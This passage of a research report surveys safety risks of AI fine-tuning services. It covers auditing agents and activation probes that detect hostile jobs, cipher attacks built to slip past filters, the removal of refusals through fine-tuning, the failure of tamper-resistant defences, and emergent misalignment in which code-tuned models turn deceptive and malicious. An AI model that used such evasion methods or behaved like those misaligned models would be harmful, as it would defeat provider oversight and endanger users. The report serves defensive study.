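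In one of the eight jobs, only 1% of the examples were hostile (ten among 990 ordinary ones), but the attack still worked on GPT-4.1. That is a much smaller share than in the experiments described so far, in which harmful examples made up all or a large part of the training. The agent usually missed the attack when it read a few examples at a time, and needed the summary of the whole file to find it. A supplier could not necessarily do the same damage to a company's customers, because the harmful behaviour in this job depended on a particular way of asking that ordinary users wouldn't know.

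With all its tools, the agent caught every type of attack at least some of the time. It did worst on a fine-tuning job whose data showed no visible sign of its purpose. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent with misleading training data and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. For example, a model tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful. The customer in such a case has done nothing wrong, but the model may still be unfit for release. Other alarms were mistakes about the data, as when the agent took a protein dataset for false medical information. A provider should count both kinds as false alarms when deciding whether to close an account, but only the second kind when deciding whether to release the model.

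#### How firm the 1% is

The 1% false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of five harmless models. If the audits were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 5.4%. However, each model was audited twenty times, so the audits were not independent, and a real service would receive a far greater variety of harmless data.

The results also changed sharply with small changes to the set-up. When the agent had every tool in the last row except the ability to run programs, it caught only 4.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but 59.5% at 5%. Losing that one tool is unlikely to explain such a low result at 1%. More likely, two or three harmless audits happened to score near the top of the scale, so keeping false alarms to 1% required a threshold too high to be useful.

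Repeating the audit seems to help detect hostile jobs. Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit each job and an eleventh review their work and investigate further. When the agents could only inspect the data and question the two models, this method caught the attack in 49.4% of audits of hostile jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A basic single audit cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Eleven audits would therefore add roughly a tenth to the price of a job, perhaps more because the eleventh agent also reads the others' work.

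Claude Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, and today's models are much more capable, so the same design would probably catch more now. But hostile customers also have better models, and the published figures are still the best basis for a calculation.

### What the figures mean for 100,000 jobs

Most customers of a fine-tuning service are honest, and this makes even a low false-alarm rate expensive. Take a provider that runs 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are hostile (an assumed number). With a detection rate of 56.2% and a false-alarm rate of 1%:

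- hostile jobs caught: 100 × 0.562 ≈ 56
- hostile jobs missed: 100 − 56 = 44
- false alarms: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

The provider gets 1,055 alarms, of which about one in nineteen is real. In general, if b is the hostile share of all jobs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b)).

The answer depends heavily on b, which an outsider can only guess:

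| Hostile jobs in 100,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 56 | 44 | 999 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 438 | 990 | 36% |

At an hour per alarm, one person could check the 1,055 alarms in about seven months, which is manageable for a large provider. Closing every flagged account automatically would be much worse, because it would punish about eighteen honest customers for each hostile one. Such an alarm is a reason to hold the model for human review or to release it with closer monitoring.

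Uncertainty in f matters more here than uncertainty in d. If the true false-alarm rate were 5.4%, the agent would raise nearly 5,400 false alarms, and only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Even a method with no false alarms in 100 harmless audits could have a true rate of up to about 3%, or some 3,000 false alarms at this scale. A provider could resolve this uncertainty fairly cheaply by running the agent on a few thousand past jobs from customers it has good reason to trust.

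The figure of 44 missed jobs is probably too low. The detection rate is an average over eight attacks in equal numbers, but a capable customer would choose the attack the agent catches least often. Hostile customers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, the chance that at least one of three attempts got through would be 1 − 0.562³, or 82%. Identity checks help because they stop a customer the provider has already caught from opening another account and trying again.

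### Probes that read the model's internal activity

Besides auditing the tuned model once before release, a provider can monitor it while it serves requests. Because the model runs on the provider's machines, the provider can monitor its internal activity as well as the text it produces.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests this idea with the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR). It covers one class of attack, which trains a model to handle harmful requests in cipher so that a text filter does not detect them. The benchmark also includes harmless jobs, such as general question answering and protein science, because a monitor that blocks everything would be useless. Each job fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

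The monitor is a linear probe, a classifier of the kind mentioned in the previous section. As the model finishes reading a request, the probe takes the activity h of one middle layer, a long list of numbers, and computes a weighted sum. In the usual form,

p = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are the probe's learned weights, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1 that the request is harmful. The provider can block requests above one threshold and send those in a middle band for review. The calculation adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model.

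The researchers trained a single probe on activity from many tuned models, harmless and hostile, so that it would learn what harmful requests have in common across them. They then tested it on new requests, including requests in codes that had played no part in its training. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the test sets for the probe and three alternatives:

| Monitor | Accuracy on harmful requests in code | Accuracy on models with harmless tuning |
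|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0–0.2% | 65.9–99.8% |
| A separate frontier model, told to look for codes | 45.8–100% | 83.0–99.7% |
| The tuned model, asked to check its own input | 87.4–99.9% | 86.0–99.9% |
| Probe | 96.8–100% | 99.6–100% |

The probe therefore missed between 0% and 3.2% of harmful coded requests, and its error rate on harmlessly tuned models ranged from 0% to 0.4%. The second range only approximates the false-alarm rate, because those tests also included some plainly harmful requests. The rate would also change with the threshold. The tuned model did fairly well at checking itself, but a provider shouldn't rely on this, because a hostile customer could have trained it to approve everything.

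The probe seems to work because, as the previous section suggested, training can remove refusals while leaving the signs of harm inside the model largely intact. There also appear to be many of these signs. When the researchers removed the information their first probe used and trained another on what was left, the second worked nearly as well, and so did the next hundred or so. Erasing a single signal therefore would not hide a request from every possible probe. But each probe uses only some of the signals and may miss harm that shows up in the others.

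#### Requests are not jobs

These percentages can't be compared directly with the auditing agent's, because the agent judges each job once, while the probe judges every request. If a harmless support assistant receives 10,000 requests a day, an error rate of 0.4% produces 40 false alarms a day from that one model. The 0.4% therefore can't replace the 1% in the calculation for 100,000 jobs.

The probe also has more chances to catch a hostile customer when it judges many requests. At the worst miss rate of 3.2%, the chance of missing five harmful requests in a row would be about one in thirty million if the misses were independent, but they would not be, because a customer could look for the kind of request the probe reliably misses. A sensible rule would be to alert a reviewer when the share of flagged requests for one model is well above the share for harmless models. No published result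 gives the accuracy of such a rule.

The most serious gap in the evidence is that the benchmark did not include attackers who know about the probe and adapt to it. The probe also depended on training examples similar to the attack. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar codes, and adding a single family of codes to its training data improved it greatly, so there is less reason to expect it to detect a different kind of attack.

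The threat may grow as models improve. The researchers could not make this class of attack work properly on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama because it reasoned too poorly in code. Larger models did better. A provider offering its most capable model for fine-tuning therefore has more reason to use probes than one offering a small model.

Probes and audits would work well together. A provider could use an audit's risk score to decide which models to monitor closely, so that an uncertain alarm leads to extra scrutiny instead of a ban. Egler and colleagues propose letting the auditing agent use probes during the audit itself.

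### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing the service on which most of this evidence was gathered. It closed to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will close to everyone on 6 January 2027. Since 2 July 2026, only organisations that had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days can start a job.

Tuned models can run for as long as their base models do. OpenAI has scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October 2026, along with o4-mini, the only model open to reinforcement fine-tuning. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions will shut down on 14 January 2027, as will the versions tuned from them. A model tuned on the last possible day will run for little more than a week unless the customer can arrange dedicated capacity.

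The public timeline gives no reason for closing the service. According to Tessl, a software company that covered the notice to customers, the explanation was that newer frontier models reduce the need for fine-tuning. A customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a forum discussion, repeats the argument that models from GPT-5.5 onwards will follow instructions well enough without it. Another customer guesses that OpenAI wants the computing power for other things. Tessl points out that OpenAI was recommending fine-tuning to businesses only a year earlier. None of the reported reasons concerns safety, and there is no evidence that hostile customers influenced the decision.

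The restrictions work as a security control, whatever the motive for them. The 2023 attack needed only a new account and a few cents, and new accounts can no longer start fine-tuning jobs. The remaining risks come from established customers and anyone who takes over their accounts.

### Where customers can still upload data

Hosted fine-tuning of OpenAI's models continues at Microsoft after OpenAI's own service ends. Microsoft extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its current customers, gave others until 31 March 2026 to join them, and said that from April it would be the only provider to offer this. Its documented checks are the data screen and release gate described earlier. Microsoft trains these models with LoRA, so it should be able to withdraw a bad adapter without affecting the base model that other customers share.

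Amazon's Bedrock accepts stored logs and customers' own graders. In 2025, Egler and colleagues also cited Google's Gemini interface as a service that lets customers fine-tune Google's models. An organisation choosing between providers should ask each one whether it screens the data, tests the tuned model and monitors live use, and whether it connects these three checks.

Qi and his colleagues concluded from their 2023 results that fine-tuning services make closed models nearly as risky as open ones, and they repeated the point for policymakers in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). This was a fair conclusion about a service whose checks missed a file of openly harmful examples. It is less true of a provider that audits jobs, monitors the model's activity and can switch the model off, because a provider can do none of these once a customer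 holds the weights. The strength of these protections depends on how much control over training the provider keeps, and some services, such as Tinker, let customers write the training code themselves.

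## Tinker and open weights: customers who control the training itself

Tinker is a hosted fine-tuning service whose customers write the training program themselves. Thinking Machines, an AI company that Mira Murati co-founded with other researchers from OpenAI, launched it in October 2025. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the customer's program runs on an ordinary computer and sends instructions to the company's graphics processors. The program can generate answers from the model, calculate how a set of examples should change the weights, apply the change and save the result.

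The customer also chooses the loss function, the formula that training tries to make smaller. In supervised fine-tuning this is normally

L = −Σ log p(token),

where p is the probability the model gives each token of the supplied answer, so a smaller loss means the model is more likely to write that answer. Tinker has several standard loss functions built in, and Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* explains how customers can write their own. The service trains only adapters. It puts them on open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, with between one billion and more than a trillion weights.

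### How much of Microsoft's set-up a customer gets

A Tinker customer has much the same control as Microsoft's researchers had in the one-prompt experiment. The customer chooses the prompts, writes the grader and runs the training code. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer's program collects the model's answers, scores them however the customer likes, and sends each answer back with its advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces it. The grader doesn't have to run on the provider's machines. The customer can also get the weights, as explained below.

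The service's design would therefore not prevent a customer from repeating the experiment, though nobody seems to have published an attempt. The result might differ on Tinker's largest models, which are about fifty times the size of the largest one Microsoft tested. When Thinking Machines released its own model, Inkling, in July 2026, it was still studying how fine-tuning on Tinker affects safety behaviour.

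The answers and their advantages still pass through the provider's machines, so it could check whether harmful answers tend to get positive advantages and refusals negative ones. This could expose a hostile grader without access to the grader. An unusual loss function would make the pattern harder to interpret. Thinking Machines doesn't appear to have publicly described any such check.

### The stage between queries and open weights

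In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the summer of 2026, Thinking Machines accepts that customers who can fine-tune a model can do more harm with it than customers who can only query it. The company argues that hosted fine-tuning is still less risky than releasing the weights, because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access.

Thinking Machines proposes that developers widen access to a powerful model in stages. Defenders, such as security teams, would query it first so they could fix weaknesses before the public got access. Vetted defenders could fine-tune it to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could examine its weights. The public would get monitored access before any release of the weights, which might never happen for some models. The company admits it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify each step.

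Thinking Machines skipped most of this for Inkling. Four outside organisations tested the model early, but the company then released the weights and opened the model for fine-tuning on the same day. It had judged that the release would probably add little to the risk from open models already available.

Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) let the company review what hosted customers do and upload, by software or by hand, but do not require it to. The company can also suspend an account immediately for breaking the use policy or creating a security risk. Guardrails give it less control, because a customer can train away the model's own refusals. That leaves only the safeguards the provider puts around the model, such as a filter on its answers, and these work only while the model runs on the provider's machines.

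### What customers can take away

Customers can download the adapters they train, and Thinking Machines provides a command that uploads an adapter directly to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. One user, deburky, trained an adapter for a smaller version of Inkling on Tinker and published it there as *Inkling-Small LoRA*. Nothing suggests that this adapter is harmful, but if it were, closing the user's Tinker account would not stop anyone from using it.

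An adapter works only with its base model, so a provider that keeps the base model private can make a downloaded adapter practically useless by closing the customer's account. If the base model is public, anyone with the adapter can load it onto their own copy and have the complete tuned model. Tinker's customers train open-weight models, so closing an account ends their use of the service, but they can still use whatever they have already downloaded.

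The contract allows customers to download certain open models, but not Thinking Machines' own models unless the company agrees. This exclusion matters little for Inkling, because the company has published the model's weights. But a provider could offer a private model on the same terms, let customers write all the training code, and still be able to switch off every model the customers made.

Losing a Tinker account is still a nuisance. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), just running Inkling takes at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory if the model is compressed and 2 terabytes if it isn't. A banned customer can rent that hardware or find another host, but loses an easy way to train the model further. The contract also guarantees departing customers thirty days to export their work, unless the company removes them for a breach. That exception affects only customers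 who haven't already downloaded their work.

### Who gets in, and what the rules forbid

During Tinker's trial period, Thinking Machines approved customers from a waiting list. BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* described this as vetting that could help keep out people who wanted to build harmful models. The company dropped the list on 12 December 2025, announcing in *Tinker: General Availability and Vision Input* that everybody could use the service. Customers must give accurate account details and confirm that they are not under sanctions, but the published terms mention no check on what they plan to train.

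The service's rules forbid unlawful, fraudulent, hateful and otherwise harmful uses, and let the company decide what counts. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) is more specific and covers the company's own models, including copies that people have downloaded and modified. It forbids using them to help create weapons capable of causing mass casualties, write malicious code, attack critical infrastructure, commit fraud or produce sexual content involving minors, among many other uses. It also forbids removing a model's safeguards in order to do any of these things. This seems to allow researchers to remove a model's refusals and study the effect.

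On Tinker, the company can enforce these rules by suspending accounts. It has only legal remedies against someone with a downloaded copy, and it must first find out about the misuse. Inkling also carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which places no limits on how people use the model, so it is unclear how far the policy binds someone who got the weights from a third party.

### Testing Inkling without its refusals

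As released, Inkling refuses harmful requests fairly reliably. It scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, which Thinking Machines used as a refusal test (higher is safer), and 78% on FORTRESS, a harder set of requests about weapons and violence. But the company says it cannot rely on refusals as a lasting safeguard once the weights are public, because anyone can train the model to stop refusing. Its evidence includes the refusal direction described in the first section.

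To find out what Inkling could do without its refusals, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions gave no new help with the dangerous tasks and remained comparable to open models already available for download. The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

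If a model that refuses dangerous requests scores zero on questions about a dangerous pathogen, it may not know the answers or it may be refusing to give them. Only a lack of knowledge offers much protection after hostile fine-tuning. Removing the refusals before testing shows whether the model has the knowledge.

The published evidence is thin, however. Thinking Machines states its conclusion but does not report the altered models' scores or how much training they received. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than those that American AI labs usually publish. The altered models seem to have been trained only to comply. An attacker with money and expertise could also teach the model specialist material, so the test may underestimate the worst case.

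Another weakness of comparing a new model with existing open models is that the baseline moves with each release. If each model can be slightly more capable than the last without adding "material" risk, small increases in risk could add up to a large one. Thinking Machines does expect its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

A firm that builds a support assistant on Inkling needs to know whether its own copy still refuses after fine-tuning, and the test does not show that either. The company advises such firms to run their own safety evaluations and put filters around the model.

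### Defences built to survive hostile fine-tuning

Many researchers have tried to make safety behaviour harder to remove. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen of these defences. Most try to stop harmful training from working. A few let it work but aim to ruin the model's general ability, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model.

A common design trains the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights or internal activity. In simplified form, the developer minimises

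max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ·L_c(θ).

θ is the model's weights, δ is a change to them, and Δ is the set of changes the developer has prepared for. L_align is low when the model is safe and useful, L_c is low when it keeps its general ability, and λ sets the balance between them. The developer repeatedly looks for the worst change in Δ and trains the model to behave well even after that change. The formula covers only changes in Δ. Fine-tuning makes many small changes, and if enough of them point in a similar direction, their total will fall outside Δ.

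Other defences simulate a short hostile fine-tuning job and prepare the model for its effects, scramble the model's internal activity on harmful requests, or link harmful and harmless behaviour so that strengthening one damages the other. Zloczower and colleagues argue that these defences share a similar limit: each prepares for a finite attack, and nothing maintains the protection after release.

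To test the argument, they applied each of six defences separately to four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They then trained the defended models, along with undefended copies, on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. Each run went through the pairs three times, making 3,375 updates. They repeated the attack at three training speeds, which gave 72 runs on defended models. They measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points in each run. Harmfulness was the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 new requests, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), and capability was the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

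In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase was 0.372 and the smallest was 0.022. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model. On Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, the defences made almost no difference by the end, when the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one scored 0.528.

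Some other runs at the highest speed went differently:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability, from release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

CTRAP is one of the defences meant to wreck the model under attack, but the attacker's model kept most of its ability. VAA did better. On Qwen3, it left the attacker with a model that scored about as well as guessing on four-option questions. On Zephyr, VAA held throughout, but it also made the model much worse for honest users. The defended model scored 0.425 before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr. A developer who wants people to adopt a model would struggle to accept that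 loss.

*TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for comparing such defences, cites a similar finding that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training steps, but in tests by other teams the best defences withstood only several hundred.

### What the builders of defences can say in reply

Delay has some value. Nine thousand harmful examples is far more than the ten or a hundred that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so a defence that fails against nine thousand might still stop a casual attacker or limit accidental damage. The experiment can't show the least training an attacker would need, because its early measurements fall in a warm-up period, when updates are deliberately small.

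The study may also understate how well defences can work. It used one dataset, ran each attack once, and included no defences that rely mainly on scrambling internal activity. One of the six defences was adapted from a method designed to remove biological knowledge. The defences still failed on Llama 3.1, but VAA's result on Zephyr suggests that long resistance is possible, at least within this budget.

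A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing the relevant documents before pretraining. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. If the data was filtered, the attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining.

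*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports related evidence from models of protein sequences trained without viral proteins. In all but the very smallest models, this filtering worsened performance on viral proteins but not on other proteins, and the effect was larger in bigger models. The paper describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but still calls the protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem.

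These results are compatible with those of Zloczower and colleagues, who measured whether a model would give harmful answers, because the filtering experiments measured whether it had the knowledge to do so. A filtered model could lose its refusals as easily as any other. It would then answer harmful requests poorly on the filtered subject and competently on the rest. Filtering is therefore useful against dangers that depend on specialist facts, as in parts of biology, but offers little protection against fraud, harassment or fake news, which need only general writing skill.

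Thinking Machines itself has doubts about filtering pretraining data. A capable model might work out the missing facts by reasoning, and dangerous knowledge may be hard to separate from ordinary technical knowledge. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for research on the safety of open-weight models. Also, only whoever pretrains the base model can filter its pretraining data. An organisation that adapts someone else's model can ask whether the developer filtered the data and tested the model without refusals, but it can't add filtering later.

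### What a provider can still do at each level of access

The table assumes that the customer's model runs on the provider's machines at every level except the last. No provider can take back answers a customer has already received.

| Customer controls | Provider can see | Provider can limit | Provider can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The training file, the tuned model, and its live requests and answers | Which files it accepts, which models pass the release gate, and who may use them | It can withdraw the tuned model and close the account |
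| Grader | The prompts, the model's answers and their scores, but the grader itself only if the provider runs it | All of the above, and which graders or scores it accepts | It can withdraw the tuned model and close the account |
| Training code | The examples and instructions that reach its machines, and the tuned model while it stays there, but not the customer's own program | Which base models it offers, how much training it allows, and whether customers can download the result | It can stop further training and hosted use, but cannot recall a downloaded adapter, which keeps working if the base model is public |
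| Weights | Only what the holder chooses to publish | What it releases in the first place, and afterwards only what a licence or court can enforce | Nothing in copies that others already hold, though it can withhold later models |

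## Harmless company data that weakens safety by accident

A company can weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data, with no attacker involved. Qi and colleagues, who undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten hostile examples, also fine-tuned the model for one pass on Alpaca and, separately, on Dolly. Both are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. The share of harmful requests that received the most harmful kind of answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, it rose from below 1% to 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly.

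These rises are much smaller than those from hostile data, but they can affect more people, because a company offers its model to the public. Stanford HAI gives the example of an educational app for schools whose maker doesn't realise that fine-tuning removed the safeguards.

Larger update steps and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than refusals on other subjects in every case that Qi and colleagues examined, so a quick test on one subject could miss the damage.

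### What later experiments measured

The largest rise in attack success comes from one of the smallest datasets. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all of Llama-3.1-8B's weights on 100 Alpaca examples. After five passes through the data, or 25 updates, the attack success rate had risen from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. Two versions of the Llama model that had refused every test request ended with attack success rates of 85.7% and 59.6%.

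The settings were probably harsher than a competent team would choose. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples it fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and no company would deploy that model.

Adapters did much less damage in the same study, but they do not reliably prevent damage. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train six small models on 1,000 harmless examples, translated into nine languages. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) used LoRA to train three small models on medical, legal and financial data. The table gives some of the LoRA results from all three studies. Each study used its own requests and judge, so only the change within a row means much.

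| Training data | Model | Harmful requests answered before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 everyday instructions | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 2.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| 5,000 everyday instructions | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 44.8% | Guo and colleagues |
| 5,000 everyday instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 9.1% | Guo and colleagues |
| 1,000 everyday instructions | Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | Hawkins and colleagues |
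| 1,000 everyday instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | Hawkins and colleagues |
| 9,502 medical questions | Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | Paramkusham |
| 15,000 legal examples | Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 2.2% | Paramkusham |
| 15,000 financial examples | Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 11.2% | Paramkusham |

The specialist data did the least harm. In Paramkusham's two models with working refusals, it raised attack success by only 3.3 points on average, and legal data changed it by less than two points. The third model, TinyLlama, had answered every harmful request before the training. The fall in attack success in Qwen3-0.6B is probably not a real gain in safety, because the model also became less willing to answer harmless requests and may have been breaking down.

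The language of the training data also affects safety. Training in English barely changed Gemma-3-4B's safety, but after training in Portuguese, the model answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. A company that serves Portuguese speakers but tests only in English would miss this increase.

*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* used the data closest to an ordinary company's: 5,000 real pairs of messages from booking support. Across several open models with up to 8 billion weights, the average share of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits. The drop was largest when the messages still contained personal data, so companies, which usually remove such data for privacy, have a second reason to do so.

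Models already in use show the same variety. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that they often improved on some safety tests and got worse on others. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the medical model UltraMedical was safer than the model it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, so medical data doesn't determine the result by itself.

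Harmless data can also weaken guard models, which screen the requests sent to another model and its answers. Some companies fine-tune these guards to suit their own field. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* that harmless data could reduce a guard model's refusals to zero. If a company tunes its assistant and its guard on the same data, both could fail at once.

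#### A collapse caused by apostrophes

After fine-tuning on legal data, Llama 3.2 1B had an attack success rate of about 10%, but Paramkusham first reported 70% because of a scoring error. The scoring program detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe. The tuned model had started to use curly apostrophes, so the program counted those refusals as harmful answers.

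Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, usually on purpose, so a test that depends on exact wording can report a loss of safety when only the style has changed. Reading a few dozen of the supposedly harmful answers would have exposed this error.

### Models tuned for reasoning

Developers also tune models to work through problems at length before answering, usually with data about mathematics and programming. Most of the evidence suggests that models tuned this way notice fewer harmful requests, even though they think for longer.

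*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compared VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-3B, the general model it is based on. VibeThinker-3B gave unsafe responses 15.4% of the time, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B. The reasoning branch of Olmo 3 also gave more unsafe responses than the chat branch, at 7.6% compared with 3.9%. The two branches were trained on different data and with different goals, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

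Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison because users can switch thinking on or off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points across four model sizes, though the smallest rise, in the 8-billion-weight version, could be chance. Damage from training can't explain the difference, since the weights are identical. A company should therefore test its model in the mode its customers will use. It should also test the reasoning text if customers can see it, because a model may set out harmful details there before refusing in its final answer.

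These results seem to conflict with those of Cho and colleagues, whose models kept their safety behaviour through reinforcement training on mathematics and code. The difference may lie in the task and the grader. In versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement fine-tuning, the unsafe rate was 39.0% before fine-tuning, 10.3% after training on following instructions, 35.1% after mathematics and 55.7% after general tasks. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't have one predictable effect on safety.

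### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each predicts something different about what remains in the damaged model.

Forgetting, in which new training overwrites refusals along with other things the model knew, is the simplest explanation for the loss of safety but does not seem to be the main one. If it were, safety should fall roughly in step with general ability and take a lot of retraining to restore. Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relation between the change in a model's safety and the change in its knowledge. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, Llama lost 14 points of MMLU after training on 100 examples, and attack success was 75.4%. With 5,000 examples it lost another 27 points, yet attack success was slightly lower, at 71.2%. Most of the safety loss therefore appeared with far less training than most of the loss of knowledge.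 After the 100-example job, ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero, which would be strange if the model had forgotten how to refuse. Forgetting probably does contribute to the damage in long jobs, as Guo and colleagues accept.

Another explanation is based on the first few words of an answer, which, as the first section noted, heavily influence the rest. Safety training may mainly teach a model to open with something like "I'm sorry". Ordinary training data contains thousands of answers that begin by helping, so training on it changes those opening words. If so, supplying the apology should bring back the refusal. Guo and colleagues tested this on the two safety-trained Llama models by starting every answer with a fixed apology. Attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other. The opening words clearly matter a lot, but about a third of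 the second model's answers still complied after the apology.

Guo and colleagues themselves favour a failure of routing. On this account, the damaged model still represents a request as harmful, but its last layers no longer turn that information into a refusal. (A model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before.) Their first piece of evidence is a measure of how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For one block of weights and N harmful requests, they compute

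F = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ,

where g lists how much each weight in the block affects the log probability of a refusal. The largest eigenvalue of F, which they call sharpness, shows how much a small change in the most sensitive direction would matter. After 100 harmless examples, the sharpness of one set of weights in the last layer had risen 11.2 times. The equivalent figure for answering science questions was 1.2. In the middle layers, sharpness for refusals fell.

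This measure may partly restate the result it is supposed to explain. When a model is almost certain to refuse, g is close to zero because training on a refusal example would barely change the model. If refusals become less likely for any reason, g grows. That would explain some of the rise, but not why it appears only near the end of the network.

Next, they copied internal activity from the safe model into the damaged one, one layer at a time, at the point where the model begins its answer. Copying the last layer restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing, but a high figure is nearly guaranteed there because the model computes its first word directly from that layer. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is more useful to know because it suggests that the important change happens late.

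They also checked which kind of answer each layer favoured. In the damaged model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher. This fits the probe experiment described in the section on Microsoft, in which models that had stopped refusing could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

The routing account and the opening-words account are largely compatible, because the first describes where in the network the failure happens and the second describes where in the answer it happens. Most of the routing evidence also comes from the first word of the answer. Forgetting is the explanation that fits short fine-tuning jobs worst. A company's fine-tuned model can score well on knowledge tests and still recognise harmful requests internally, yet answer them. All of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion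 weights, so how well it describes the largest models is uncertain.

### Insecure code and harm in unrelated areas

The experiments described so far measured whether a model still refuses. Training on narrow data can also make a model produce harmful content that nobody asked for, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect and published their results in *Nature* in January 2026.

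Researchers fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the answer contains a security flaw the user didn't ask for. All the data was about programming. Afterwards, the models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed hostile preferences in conversations unrelated to code. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports such behaviour in up to 50% of cases, but that is the top of the range and may not be typical.

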